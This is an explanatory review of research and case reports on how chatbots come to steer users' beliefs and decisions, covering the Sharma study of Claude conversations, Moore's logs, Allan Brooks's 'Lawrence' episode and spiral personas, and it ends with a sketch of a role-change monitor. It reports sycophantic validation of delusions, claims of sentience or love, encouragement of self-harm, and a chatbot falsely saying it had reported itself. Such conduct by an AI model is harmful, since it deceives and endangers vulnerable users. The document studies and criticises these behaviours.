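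These results show that a chatbot's manner can make people somewhat more willing to act on its advice, even when they don't find it more informative. They don't show that people would let a chatbot decide whether they should leave a job or a marriage. Testing that ethically would be difficult because researchers would have to give some participants a chatbot designed to claim authority over their lives.

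## How ordinary users come to defer to a chatbot

Some people already ask ordinary chatbots to run their lives. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, did the first large-scale study of what these people ask for and how the chatbot responds, using conversations with Claude.

### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she doesn't believe they matter more. It could also write her letter to the council and misstate her opinion, so that her action doesn't fit her values even though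 she understands the facts and knows what she cares about.

Under this definition, losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a sailor who owns a GPS receiver loses nothing that matters by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

Sharma and colleagues mainly rated conversations for *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether that kind of conversation could have these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their illness. The potential exists even when the doctor behaves perfectly, so a high rating doesn't mean anyone was harmed.

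### How the researchers rated the conversations

The sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers used Clio, a tool in which language models read the transcripts and people see only summaries of many conversations at once. The analysis had four steps:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. About 7% remained, or 110,233 conversations.
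2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on seven scales. Three covered the potential to distort beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered conditions that might make this more likely: authority projection, attachment, reliance and vulnerability.
3. Opus described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The summaries include typical phrases from users, which may not be word for word.

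To check the ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This is good agreement for a subjective task, but it leaves the rates of rare events uncertain. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out that Opus wrongly rated one in 150 of the screened conversations as severe. That error would add about 735 cases, or 0.05% of the whole sample, and the highest severe rate for any kind of distortion was only 0.076%. The figures are best read as rough magnitudes, and Sharma and colleagues say much the same.

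### How common it is

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What Opus rated | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
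| Reliance | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% each for health and for society and culture. In software development, which accounts for about 40% of Claude's use, the figure was below 1%. The overall rates are therefore low partly because so much of Claude's use is programming. A chatbot that behaved the same way but was used mostly to discuss relationships would have a much higher average.

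### Scripts and verdicts

Opus found moderate or severe potential to distort actions in 13,172 conversations, usually because Claude wrote complete scripts for personal matters. In one group of conversations, users relied on Claude passively, asking "what should I say" before nearly every message to someone they were attracted to. Claude wrote the messages, including the emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users sent each message, reported the reply and asked for the next one.

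Other users asked for moral verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude often responded by calling a partner or parent "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt. Claude treated a glance or a choice of emoji as proof of love, sometimes adding a percentage. It mostly agreed too firmly with what the user already suspected, and seldom invented facts.

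Conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate, with the user building on each confirmation. Most of those involving verdicts or scripts stayed at the same level, as users came back with the next decision rather than a bigger one. This counts against the idea that asking for a script usually leads people to let a chatbot run their lives. But Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation. If Martin, the man in the invented example who asked permission to resign, had opened a new chat each time, they could not have connected the chat about his gym schedule to the one about his resignation.

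Anthropic stresses that users who defer to Claude are "not being passively manipulated". They ask for scripts and verdicts, and Claude provides them instead of turning the question back to the user. Because deference often starts with the user's own request, a safeguard that only stopped chatbots from pressuring people would miss most of it.

### Masters, mentors and gurus

Severe authority projection appeared in about 385 of the 1.5 million conversations. The moderate form was less than half as common, although severe ratings were the rarest on every other scale. One possible reason is that a title such as "Master" was enough for a conversation to be rated severe.

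The titles users give a chatbot are weak evidence that they defer to it. Sharma and colleagues took 539 conversations rated moderate or severe and sorted them by the role the user gave Claude. The most common role was an expert or mentor, with titles such as "Sensei" or "Maestro". The second most common group was conversations that Opus had misread, in which the user was the master and Claude had to play the servant. Owners and masters came third, and gods, spiritual guides, parents and husbands were less common. Some conversations were role play, and in 15 to 20 cases the phrase "Problem solved, my master" appeared in code or in Claude's own replies.

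Requests for permission show deference more clearly, because the user is giving up an actual decision. Users asked whether they could go to sleep, and one group consulted Claude before eating or taking medicine. In another group, Claude had a fully guru-like persona. It told users what their past lives and cosmic missions were, and sometimes accepted titles such as "goddess" or "mother". The users told it "you are my guru" and based major decisions on what it said.

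Severe reliance was somewhat more common than severe authority projection. One group of users asked "should I shower or eat first" and worried about running out of messages. Others asked the same anxious question again and again. Claude often told them that they were seeking reassurance, and many agreed but kept asking. About a quarter of users with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people, but most had some.

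### The link to harm

The potential for distortion generally rose with the severity of each of the four conditions. Sharma and colleagues then looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, these signs were also more common when each condition was more severe, and the link was strongest for authority projection and attachment. How users regard the chatbot may therefore better predict whether they will act on its words than how distressed they are.

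This is a correlation, and Opus made both ratings from the same transcript, so dramatic language could have raised both. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a man who already believes he is a prophet has a reason to treat a chatbot that agrees with him as divine.

Signs of real distortion appeared in users' beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) and in their actions in about 270 (0.018%). Users who had sent Claude's messages to partners and relatives often regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

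The researchers consider these figures a lower limit because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude. That is plausible, but false alarms may have pushed the figures up, since the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the method against. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, which would be the hardest to spot because a person whose values have shifted may not notice.

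### Why people approve of these conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% received a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, values or actions.

Ratings fell well below the baseline when there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, partly because the method looked for expressions of regret. But ratings stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs, since people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them can't mark it down for that.

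Ratings given in the moment may be misleading. A user can approve of an angry message to a sister at midnight, rate it highly, and be appalled by it the next morning. The users who regretted their messages support this interpretation. Another interpretation is that many people simply want to defer. Someone who is tired of choosing may ask for an instruction, follow it, and still be glad a month later. The ratings can't show which interpretation is right because users give them before seeing the consequences, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less directive reply. Selection may also contribute, since users who dislike flattery probably leave before a conversation becomes extreme.

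Each interpretation may be true of some people. Either way, a developer who trains on such ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, will tend to get a chatbot that takes charge when asked.

### Does training reward taking charge?

Developers don't usually train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations in which a bad reply could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, and kept the 360 most likely to lead to such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which replies supported the distortion.

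The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, the method Chai used to choose engaging replies, to pick the replies that the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but it didn't penalise them either.

One published example shows how hard these judgements are. A user with a report due at five hasn't eaten, can't think straight and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. Opus classed the first reply as disempowering, but the preference model scored it at 0.84 and the second at −0.14.

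Many people would make the same choice as the preference model here, since the user asked for a decision about lunch and the instruction matters for only an hour. Sharma and colleagues admit that Opus was inconsistent and sometimes treated replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". The test therefore partly measures tone, and it is weak evidence of whether preference models favour a chatbot that tells people to leave their husbands.

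### The rise during 2025

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Signs of vulnerability increased most, and moderate vulnerability appeared in about 4% of rated conversations by November.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Sharma and colleagues offer several other explanations but can't choose between them. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The kind of person who gives ratings may have changed. Fewer programmers may have complained as models made fewer mistakes in code, which would make personal conversations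 a larger share of the ratings.

Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next. If so, the trend in rated conversations is probably due in part to who was talking to Claude and what they wanted. It doesn't show that a typical conversation became riskier, since people who rate replies are a small, self-selected group.

### Small rates and large numbers

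According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI has published estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, 0.15% is about a million people.

Gizmodo reported a total of nearly three million people, but this includes users who showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and one person can belong to several of these groups. Only the 0.15% figure concerns reliance on the chatbot, and it depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for unhealthy attachment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* notes that clinicians helped the company define such attachment, though the definition is still a judgement and not a diagnosis.

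Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, and severe cases were as common as they are with Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. These could come from far fewer than 76,000 people, because someone experiencing a delusion may start several chats a day.

For the same reason, OpenAI's 0.15% of users shouldn't be compared with Claude's rate of severe reliance, which is 0.04% of conversations. If a woman has 20 chats in a week and one is alarming, she counts as one affected user, but only one of her 20 conversations counts as alarming.

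### From drafting an email to confiding

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support from a general-purpose chatbot usually begins as a by-product of other work. An employee asks for help with a tense email and complains about the colleague who will receive it. The chatbot responds warmly, so the next time something goes wrong, the employee confides in it on purpose. The researchers compare this to a friendship at work, which grows unplanned out of a shared task.

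Shi and colleagues call the process by which users come to rely on a chatbot *path-dependent*, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones more likely. A good experience raises people's opinion of the chatbot as a confidant. The chatbot is also available at any hour and never seems busy, so turning to a friend who takes a day to answer begins to seem harder. According to a national survey that Shi and colleagues cite, about a quarter of American users have turned to AI for emotional support, although only about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve it.

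The most direct evidence here comes from a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked the 981 participants at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for AI | Change in preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | +11.6% | −10.3% |
| Open-ended | +9.5% | −5.4% |
| Non-personal | Negligible | Negligible |

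The researchers assigned the topics at random, so the personal conversations themselves probably caused much of the shift.

The trial supports only part of the theory. The researchers told participants in the personal group to confide in the chatbot, so these participants didn't drift into it on their own. The open-ended group is closer to ordinary use, and its preference for humans fell by about half as much. The researchers also didn't check whether participants later called their friends less often. Participants may also have correctly learned that a chatbot is useful for some personal problems. To show path dependence in the full sense, researchers would have to follow the same people for longer and find that each choice of the chatbot made the next one more likely.

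### Young adults who call themselves dependent

People can come to depend on a chatbot by using it for work, even if they never confide in it. Of the 74 young Americans who told Milton and colleagues that they felt dependent on chatbots, only five used them for companionship. Most used them to save time on ordinary tasks, including some they had previously thought through themselves.

One participant, a programmer, had gone from writing all their own code to mostly reviewing what the chatbot produced. They felt their skills fading, but "a pressure in the world to move faster" made unaided work seem wasteful. Another participant felt a need to consult a chatbot before making any decision. Several doubted whether they still had their old abilities, which gave them another reason to ask the chatbot. None of this required a chatbot that flattered them or tried to keep them from leaving, although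 the dependent group said a chatbot's validation somewhat increased their use.

Dependent participants differed from the others more in how often they used a chatbot than in how long each session lasted. The typical dependent participant used one several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and said their use had increased a lot. Session length did not differ significantly between the groups, but Milton and colleagues counted only large differences, so it may still matter a little. Someone who asks 30 quick questions a day could feel unable to manage alone without ever having a long conversation, and a measure of time spent would miss them.

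Existing questionnaires also failed to identify dependent users. The typical participant in both groups strongly disagreed that losing access to chatbots would be unbearable. The dependent group also tended to disagree that they relied on chatbots too much, even though they had just called themselves dependent.

Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires measure the wrong thing. They may be right, but people also use the word "dependent" loosely. A student who says they "completely depended" on a chatbot to pass a maths class may not open it all summer. The researchers relied on people's descriptions of themselves and never asked anyone to go without a chatbot for a week, so they can't distinguish dependence from loose use of the word. Their participants were also regular users who had volunteered, so the 74 out of 290 don't show how common dependence is among young adults.

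Chatbot logs don't depend on people's memory of their use, as questionnaires do, but they leave out how people feel about that use and the rest of their lives. OpenAI used both methods, combining an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with surveys of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and talk of whether the AI was conscious. Even the combined data can't show what those users would have done without ChatGPT, or whether they were glad of the decisions they had left to it.

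## Case reports and chat logs of harmful conversations

Moore and colleagues had long chat histories, so unlike Sharma and colleagues, they could follow people from week to week. Their 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and one person's log has 984 conversations over 583 days. In every case, the user or a relative said the conversations had caused psychological harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

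Some of the logs begin with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and came to think things through mainly with the chatbot. Their conversations turned increasingly to divinity, and the person ended up planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. Another person, who was writing stories about the cosmos, asked the chatbot to play a prophet and later identified it with a mystical being from the stories. Nine logs contain a new pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine contain discussions of whether the AI is sentient.

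### What the chatbots and the users wrote

Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes, which are labels for things a message might do, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. For most codes, a score of 7 counted as a match. The researchers then rated a sample of 20 messages per code without seeing Gemini's scores. The last column below shows how many of Gemini's matches in that sample most of the human raters accepted.

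| What the message does | Share of messages | Matches that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot brings in metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
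| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The shares are averages over the 19 participants, which keeps the longest logs from dominating the results. One participant's log contains 31% of all the messages.

Six of the codes count as markers of sycophancy. According to the paper's introduction, these markers appear in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, but its results and Moore and colleagues' online summary give more than 70%. Both figures are high, but the markers include encouragement and restating what the user just said, which a good therapist also does. The researchers didn't code a comparable set of logs from users who weren't harmed, so the figures don't show how much more the chatbots flattered these 19 people than anyone else.

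Gemini and the human majority agreed on 78% of the sample. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, and a measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes. With p_o at 0.78 and p_e at about 0.49, kappa is 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.61 on a similar measure, which means many of these messages are hard to classify.

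Gemini's mistakes were mostly false positives. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini applied a code 49 times, while the human majority did so only 25 times. The true rates may therefore be much lower than the published ones, especially for grand significance. The figure for claims of sentience seems more reliable, since people accepted nearly all of those matches.

Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help within its next few replies in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. After a violent message, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although the paper elsewhere gives 17% for encouragement. These percentages are based on very few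 people, since only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones. When people checked Gemini's labels, they also accepted only three of its ten matches for a chatbot assisting self-harm, and three of ten for assisting violence.

### Declarations of love and longer conversations

Every participant expressed friendship or love for the chatbot. Moore and colleagues wanted to know whether such messages go with longer conversations, so for each code they fitted this equation to the messages:

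log(messages left) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the code applies, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^β₁ is a ratio. If β₁ is 0.7, about twice as much conversation follows messages with the code as follows messages without it at the same relative point. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either side. When a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

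The regression doesn't show that the endearments kept people talking, although the paper concludes that relational themes "promoted" very long conversations. Suppose one conversation has 100 messages and another has 1,000. Halfway through, the first has 50 left and the second has 500. If the chatbot says "I love you" only in the second, the regression will associate those words with a tenfold difference in the number of messages left, even if they had no effect on the user. People have more time to become intimate in long conversations, and a person who is already in love with a chatbot will write to it for longer whatever it answers.

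The counts suggest that differences between people matter a great deal here. Gemini marked 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic, or roughly 23% of all chatbot messages if chatbots wrote about half of the total. The average participant's rate was only 9.1%, so romantic messages were concentrated in the logs of some of the heaviest users, and the equation doesn't compare each person with themselves.

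The order of messages is a little more informative. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But the baseline is the rate over all the logs, including those of people who never expressed romantic interest. The farewell experiment with Jessie remains better evidence that a chatbot's words can prolong a conversation, because the researchers chose the words at random.

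### Allan Brooks and "Lawrence"

The three weeks Allan Brooks spent talking with ChatGPT in May 2025 show how someone can get from a simple question to a fixation, which rates can't show. The conversation is unusually well documented. Anthony Milton's *Man vs. Machine* (2026), a profile in *Toronto Life*, follows it almost day by day. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers wrote for his suit against OpenAI, reproduces several of the chatbot's replies. Lawyers pick quotations to win a case, but the two accounts agree on most of what the chatbot wrote.

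Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario in his late forties, had no diagnosis of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years to help with emails, recipes and worries about his separation. On 6 May he watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, then asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. It explained pi correctly. He then said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

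Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time. Within 36 messages of his first question, the chatbot had told him that he had "pierced the veil". It had moved from explaining mathematics to describing what kind of man Brooks was, much as Martin's chatbot moved from discussing his week to describing his true self. When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, the chatbot answered, "Not even remotely crazy." When he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who found it all exciting.

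Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler he used to joke about hiring when he got rich. Lawrence named the theory "chronoarithmics", had him run computer code that he couldn't read, and told him by 8 May that they had something worth patenting. It then claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. On 15 May, nine days after the question about pi, Brooks sent warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others, which Lawrence had urged him to send and had helped to write. By this point it was hard to say who was leading, because the idea about numbers was Brooks's but nearly every practical step came from the chatbot.

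Hardly anyone answered. On 17 May Lawrence told him that a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains. He was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and barely eating. His older brother visited, was alarmed and told him to snap out of it.

Lawrence's reply about the brother, which the complaint dates to 19 May, is the clearest example of a guru-like persona in the case. It expressed sympathy, said the brother hadn't been there for the whole process and didn't know what Lawrence knew, listed reasons why Brooks wasn't deluded, and added that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil". It also offered to write a simpler version of the story for the brother. On this view, the brother doubted the theory because he wasn't ready for it, so his doubts couldn't count against it. Lawrence didn't tell Brooks to avoid his brother,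 and insisting that he cut off his family might have put Brooks on his guard.

Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, according to Tech Justice Law Project, so he was not simply gullible. On 13 May he asked the chatbot, Lawrence, whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop that existed only inside their conversation, and it said no. The question was excellent, but he was relying on the chatbot to tell him whether he should trust it.

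Brooks stopped believing in his theory after consulting a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, though not the first time he asked. He had initially described the theory as if it were true, and Gemini had answered that if it worked he would be a modern Einstein. He paid more attention to the compliment than to the "if". On 24 May he asked again with a neutral, hypothetical question, and Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real at "approaching 0%". He then spent half an hour relaying arguments between Gemini and Lawrence until Lawrence conceded. He already had doubts by then, because he had written to dozens of junior researchers about a message from aliens and none had replied. It is impossible to say how much Gemini, the new wording and the lack of replies each contributed to his change of mind.

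Lawrence then apologised at length and said it had reported itself to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly made this claim falsely. The apologies, which the complaint presents as an acknowledgement of manipulation, are poor evidence of what had happened inside the system, because the chatbot was agreeing with Brooks that he was a victim just as it had agreed with him when he thought he was a genius.

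The complaint also cites an automated analysis of one long conversation. CP24 (2025) reports that classifiers developed by OpenAI flagged 83% of ChatGPT's more than 200 messages for "over-validation" and over 90% for affirming that Brooks was unique. This confirms that ChatGPT flattered Brooks in that conversation, but it doesn't establish the suit's claim that flattery caused his delusion. Brooks's friends had encouraged him too, and he was short of sleep. He also smoked a lot of cannabis towards the end, but that came too late to explain how the belief began. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*.

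The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues collected 17 similar cases from news articles published between April and June 2025 (summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Some people believed that they were awakening spiritually, had a mission or had uncovered a hidden truth. Others believed that the AI was sentient or god-like, or that it loved them. In some cases, harmless practical use had turned into a consuming fixation. Brooks's story fits this pattern closely, but journalists tend to choose cases with a clear and dramatic arc, so these 17 can't show that the pattern is typical.

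### Spiral personas

Brooks mostly kept Lawrence to himself, but in the spring of 2025 other people began to publish their chatbots' characters. Users posted many long manifestos on Reddit by personas they said they had "awakened", usually in GPT-4o. Many of these texts focused on spirals, recursion and consciousness. One writer who reviewed hundreds of the accounts by hand called the characters "spiral personas" and described a rough sequence that many of them followed.

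First the user announces that a being with a name has emerged in their chatbot. The user then starts posting as a "dyad" with it, often with a joint title and a row of symbols as a signature, and stops posting about older interests. After some weeks the dyad has a project, such as a new forum, a philosophical treatise or a campaign for AI rights. Many users also share prompts with others. A "seed" is a short text that others can paste into a chatbot to call up a similar character, and a "spore" is a longer record meant to restore one particular character, perhaps in another company's model.

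None of this requires a chatbot that wants to reproduce. Language models readily take on a character, and the mystical manner may come easily, since two of Lu and colleagues' models produced it under strong steering. The writer tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked. Once such texts exist, the ones that people like to copy will spread, as chain letters do. One participant in Moore and colleagues' logs did the same thing privately. They asked for a ritual message to preserve a chatbot's personality, pasted it into conversation after conversation and kept revising it, while the chatbot told them they had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

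The writer also argued that most of these relationships were parasitic, meaning that the persona harmed its user and got itself copied. A reader correctly objected that no data supported this. The writer had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. Public posts show that people spent a lot of time on their personas and often held strange beliefs about them, but not whether they were sleeping, working and seeing their friends, or how they had been a year earlier. The writer later softened the claim, saying that the relationships seemed parasitic rather than that they clearly were.

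The word "parasitic" also draws attention away from the users' reasons. Some apparently believed they were helping a fellow being in trouble. That would be misguided if the being doesn't exist, but it was still a choice. Others may have enjoyed feeling special. The wave began to subside in August 2025, when OpenAI briefly withdrew GPT-4o. The timing is consistent with something particular to that model having contributed to the wave, though fashions also fade on their own.

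### A priest by design

Some developers deliberately offer a chatbot as a spiritual guide. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot named Father Justin to answer questions about the faith. It appeared as an animated figure in a priest's collar. Users soon posted exchanges in which it claimed to be a real priest, and it even heard a confession and granted absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can do. Within days the organisation removed the collar and the title and presented the character as a lay theologian called Justin.

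Catholic Answers meant its chatbot to be a knowledgeable guide, but probably did not intend it to forgive sins. The chatbot seems to have assumed that authority because it was given the persona of a priest, and priests hear confessions in the texts that models learn from. A persona can therefore be partly intended and partly emergent, and a chatbot given a religious office may also assume the powers of that office.

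In other respects Father Justin and Lawrence were very different. Anyone who opened Father Justin knew they were consulting a religious character, and could compare its answers with published doctrine or ask a living priest. Because everybody encountered the same character, complaints piled up quickly and one organisation could change it for all of them. Brooks, by contrast, had asked about pi. Nobody had designed or tested the Lawrence persona, and no one else encountered it. It and Brooks had made up its doctrine, chronoarithmics, so there were no independent experts in it to consult. An intended guide might still do more harm in some cases, because it starts with an authority that Lawrence took days to acquire, and because a believer may find a priest harder to contradict than a butler.

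Moore and colleagues' participant who asked for a prophet falls between the two. The user chose the role for a piece of writing, and both user and chatbot treated it as fiction at first. Another participant also began with fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. Evidently, a user who agrees to a role at the start can see it differently two months later.

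### How common, and compared with what?

Harmful cases reach researchers because something went wrong. Moore and colleagues recruited partly through a support group and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so it is unsurprising that delusions are common throughout the logs they kept. The seven suits that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of bereaved families and of survivors, are selected even more strictly. Psychiatric records are a broader source, but they include a case only if the patient mentions the chatbot and the doctor writes it down. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and colleagues of case notes from a large psychiatric service, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful part.

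Good outcomes are just as hard to count. In a survey of users of the companion app Replika, about 3% volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. They may be wrong about that, as may people who blame a chatbot for harm, but a collection of harmful cases would never include them.

Pat Pataranutaporn's team at the MIT Media Lab generated more than 2,000 simulated scenarios from 18 publicly reported cases. He described the work as a first step in the absence of better data. Researchers can use such simulations to find the kinds of conversation in which chatbots respond badly, but not to estimate how many real people have those conversations.

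Cause is harder still to establish, because people had delusions about machines long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them through invisible wires. A chatbot might bring on an illness that would not otherwise have occurred, speed up one that was coming, keep one going, or merely provide its subject matter, and the same transcript could fit all four. Brooks's case gives some support to the third possibility, since his belief survived repeated doubts while Lawrence kept answering them, but he gave it up within about an hour of a firm contradiction. However, this is only one case, and people with a psychotic illness often hold on to a delusion whatever anyone tells them.

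Training that rewards agreement makes it at least plausible that chatbots influence users. Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist who worked on the study of the 19 logs, worries in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that users will mistake feeling good for getting better.

Another problem is that excerpts can leave out relevant messages. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide, and his parents are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Their lawyer told PolitiFact that ChatGPT had "relentlessly validated" everything he said. OpenAI replied that the suit quotes selected portions, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Both statements could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and say something dangerous in another. The full transcripts, which OpenAI gave the court under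 seal, would show what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not what he would have done if he had never used it.

Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Researchers could use those cases to look for people who had conversations like Brooks's and were not harmed.

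## Detecting a change of frame during a conversation

Allan Brooks repeatedly asked his chatbot whether he was losing touch with reality, and it kept reassuring him. A separate program might have detected the change of frame sooner because it would not have been playing the chatbot's persona, Lawrence. It would need to follow the whole conversation, since "you're ready" is harmless from a running coach but dangerous from a chatbot that someone treats as an oracle.

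### Four things to track

The design below is an illustration, not an existing product. After each exchange, a program outside the chatbot updates a short record with four entries:

- the role the chatbot speaks in, such as planner, coach, fictional character or spiritual guide
- who makes the decisions, and about what
- whether the chatbot offers its claims as fiction, guess or fact
- how confident those claims sound, and what new evidence supports them

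The program compares each new record with the last arrangement the user agreed to, because comparing it only with the previous message would miss a gradual change.

If the user asks for a new role, the program records the role and its limits without raising an alarm. It raises an alarm when the chatbot goes beyond those limits, or when a claim introduced as fiction or a guess is later treated as fact without new evidence.

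Bayes' rule gives an exact meaning to "without new evidence":

odds after a message = odds before × P(message if the claim is true) / P(message if the claim is false)

Suppose a man gives his theory a 10% chance of being right, and then it is endorsed by an expert who endorses 90% of true theories and 10% of false ones. The expert is nine times as likely to endorse a true theory as a false one, so the odds that the theory is right rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a 50% chance. A chatbot that would praise the theory whether or not it was right provides no evidence, so the chance should stay at 10% however often the chatbot praises it.

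People who don't know that a chatbot is flattering them can't correct for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who reasoned perfectly but took the chatbot to be impartial. They began undecided and talked with it for 100 rounds. With sycophancy set at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, some quickly became confident of the truth and others of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none ended up confidently wrong. Detection therefore can't depend on a sensible user noticing the problem.

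The record for Martin's invented conversation, which began with a gym schedule and ended with permission to resign, might look like this:

| Exchange | Chatbot's role | Who decides | Claims and evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weekly schedule | Planner | Martin | Suggestions | No alarm |
| 2. Missed gym evenings | Planner | Martin, from three ideas | Praise for self-discipline, against the evidence | Note the flattery |
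| 3. Daily instructions | Instructor, as Martin asked | Chatbot, about his mornings | Instructions | Record the change and settle its limits |
| 4. What his tiredness means | Judge of his true self | Chatbot, about who he is | A guess stated as fact, based on one bad day | Alarm |
| 5. Resigning on Friday | Someone who grants permission | Chatbot, about his job | A confident verdict with no new evidence | Alarm |

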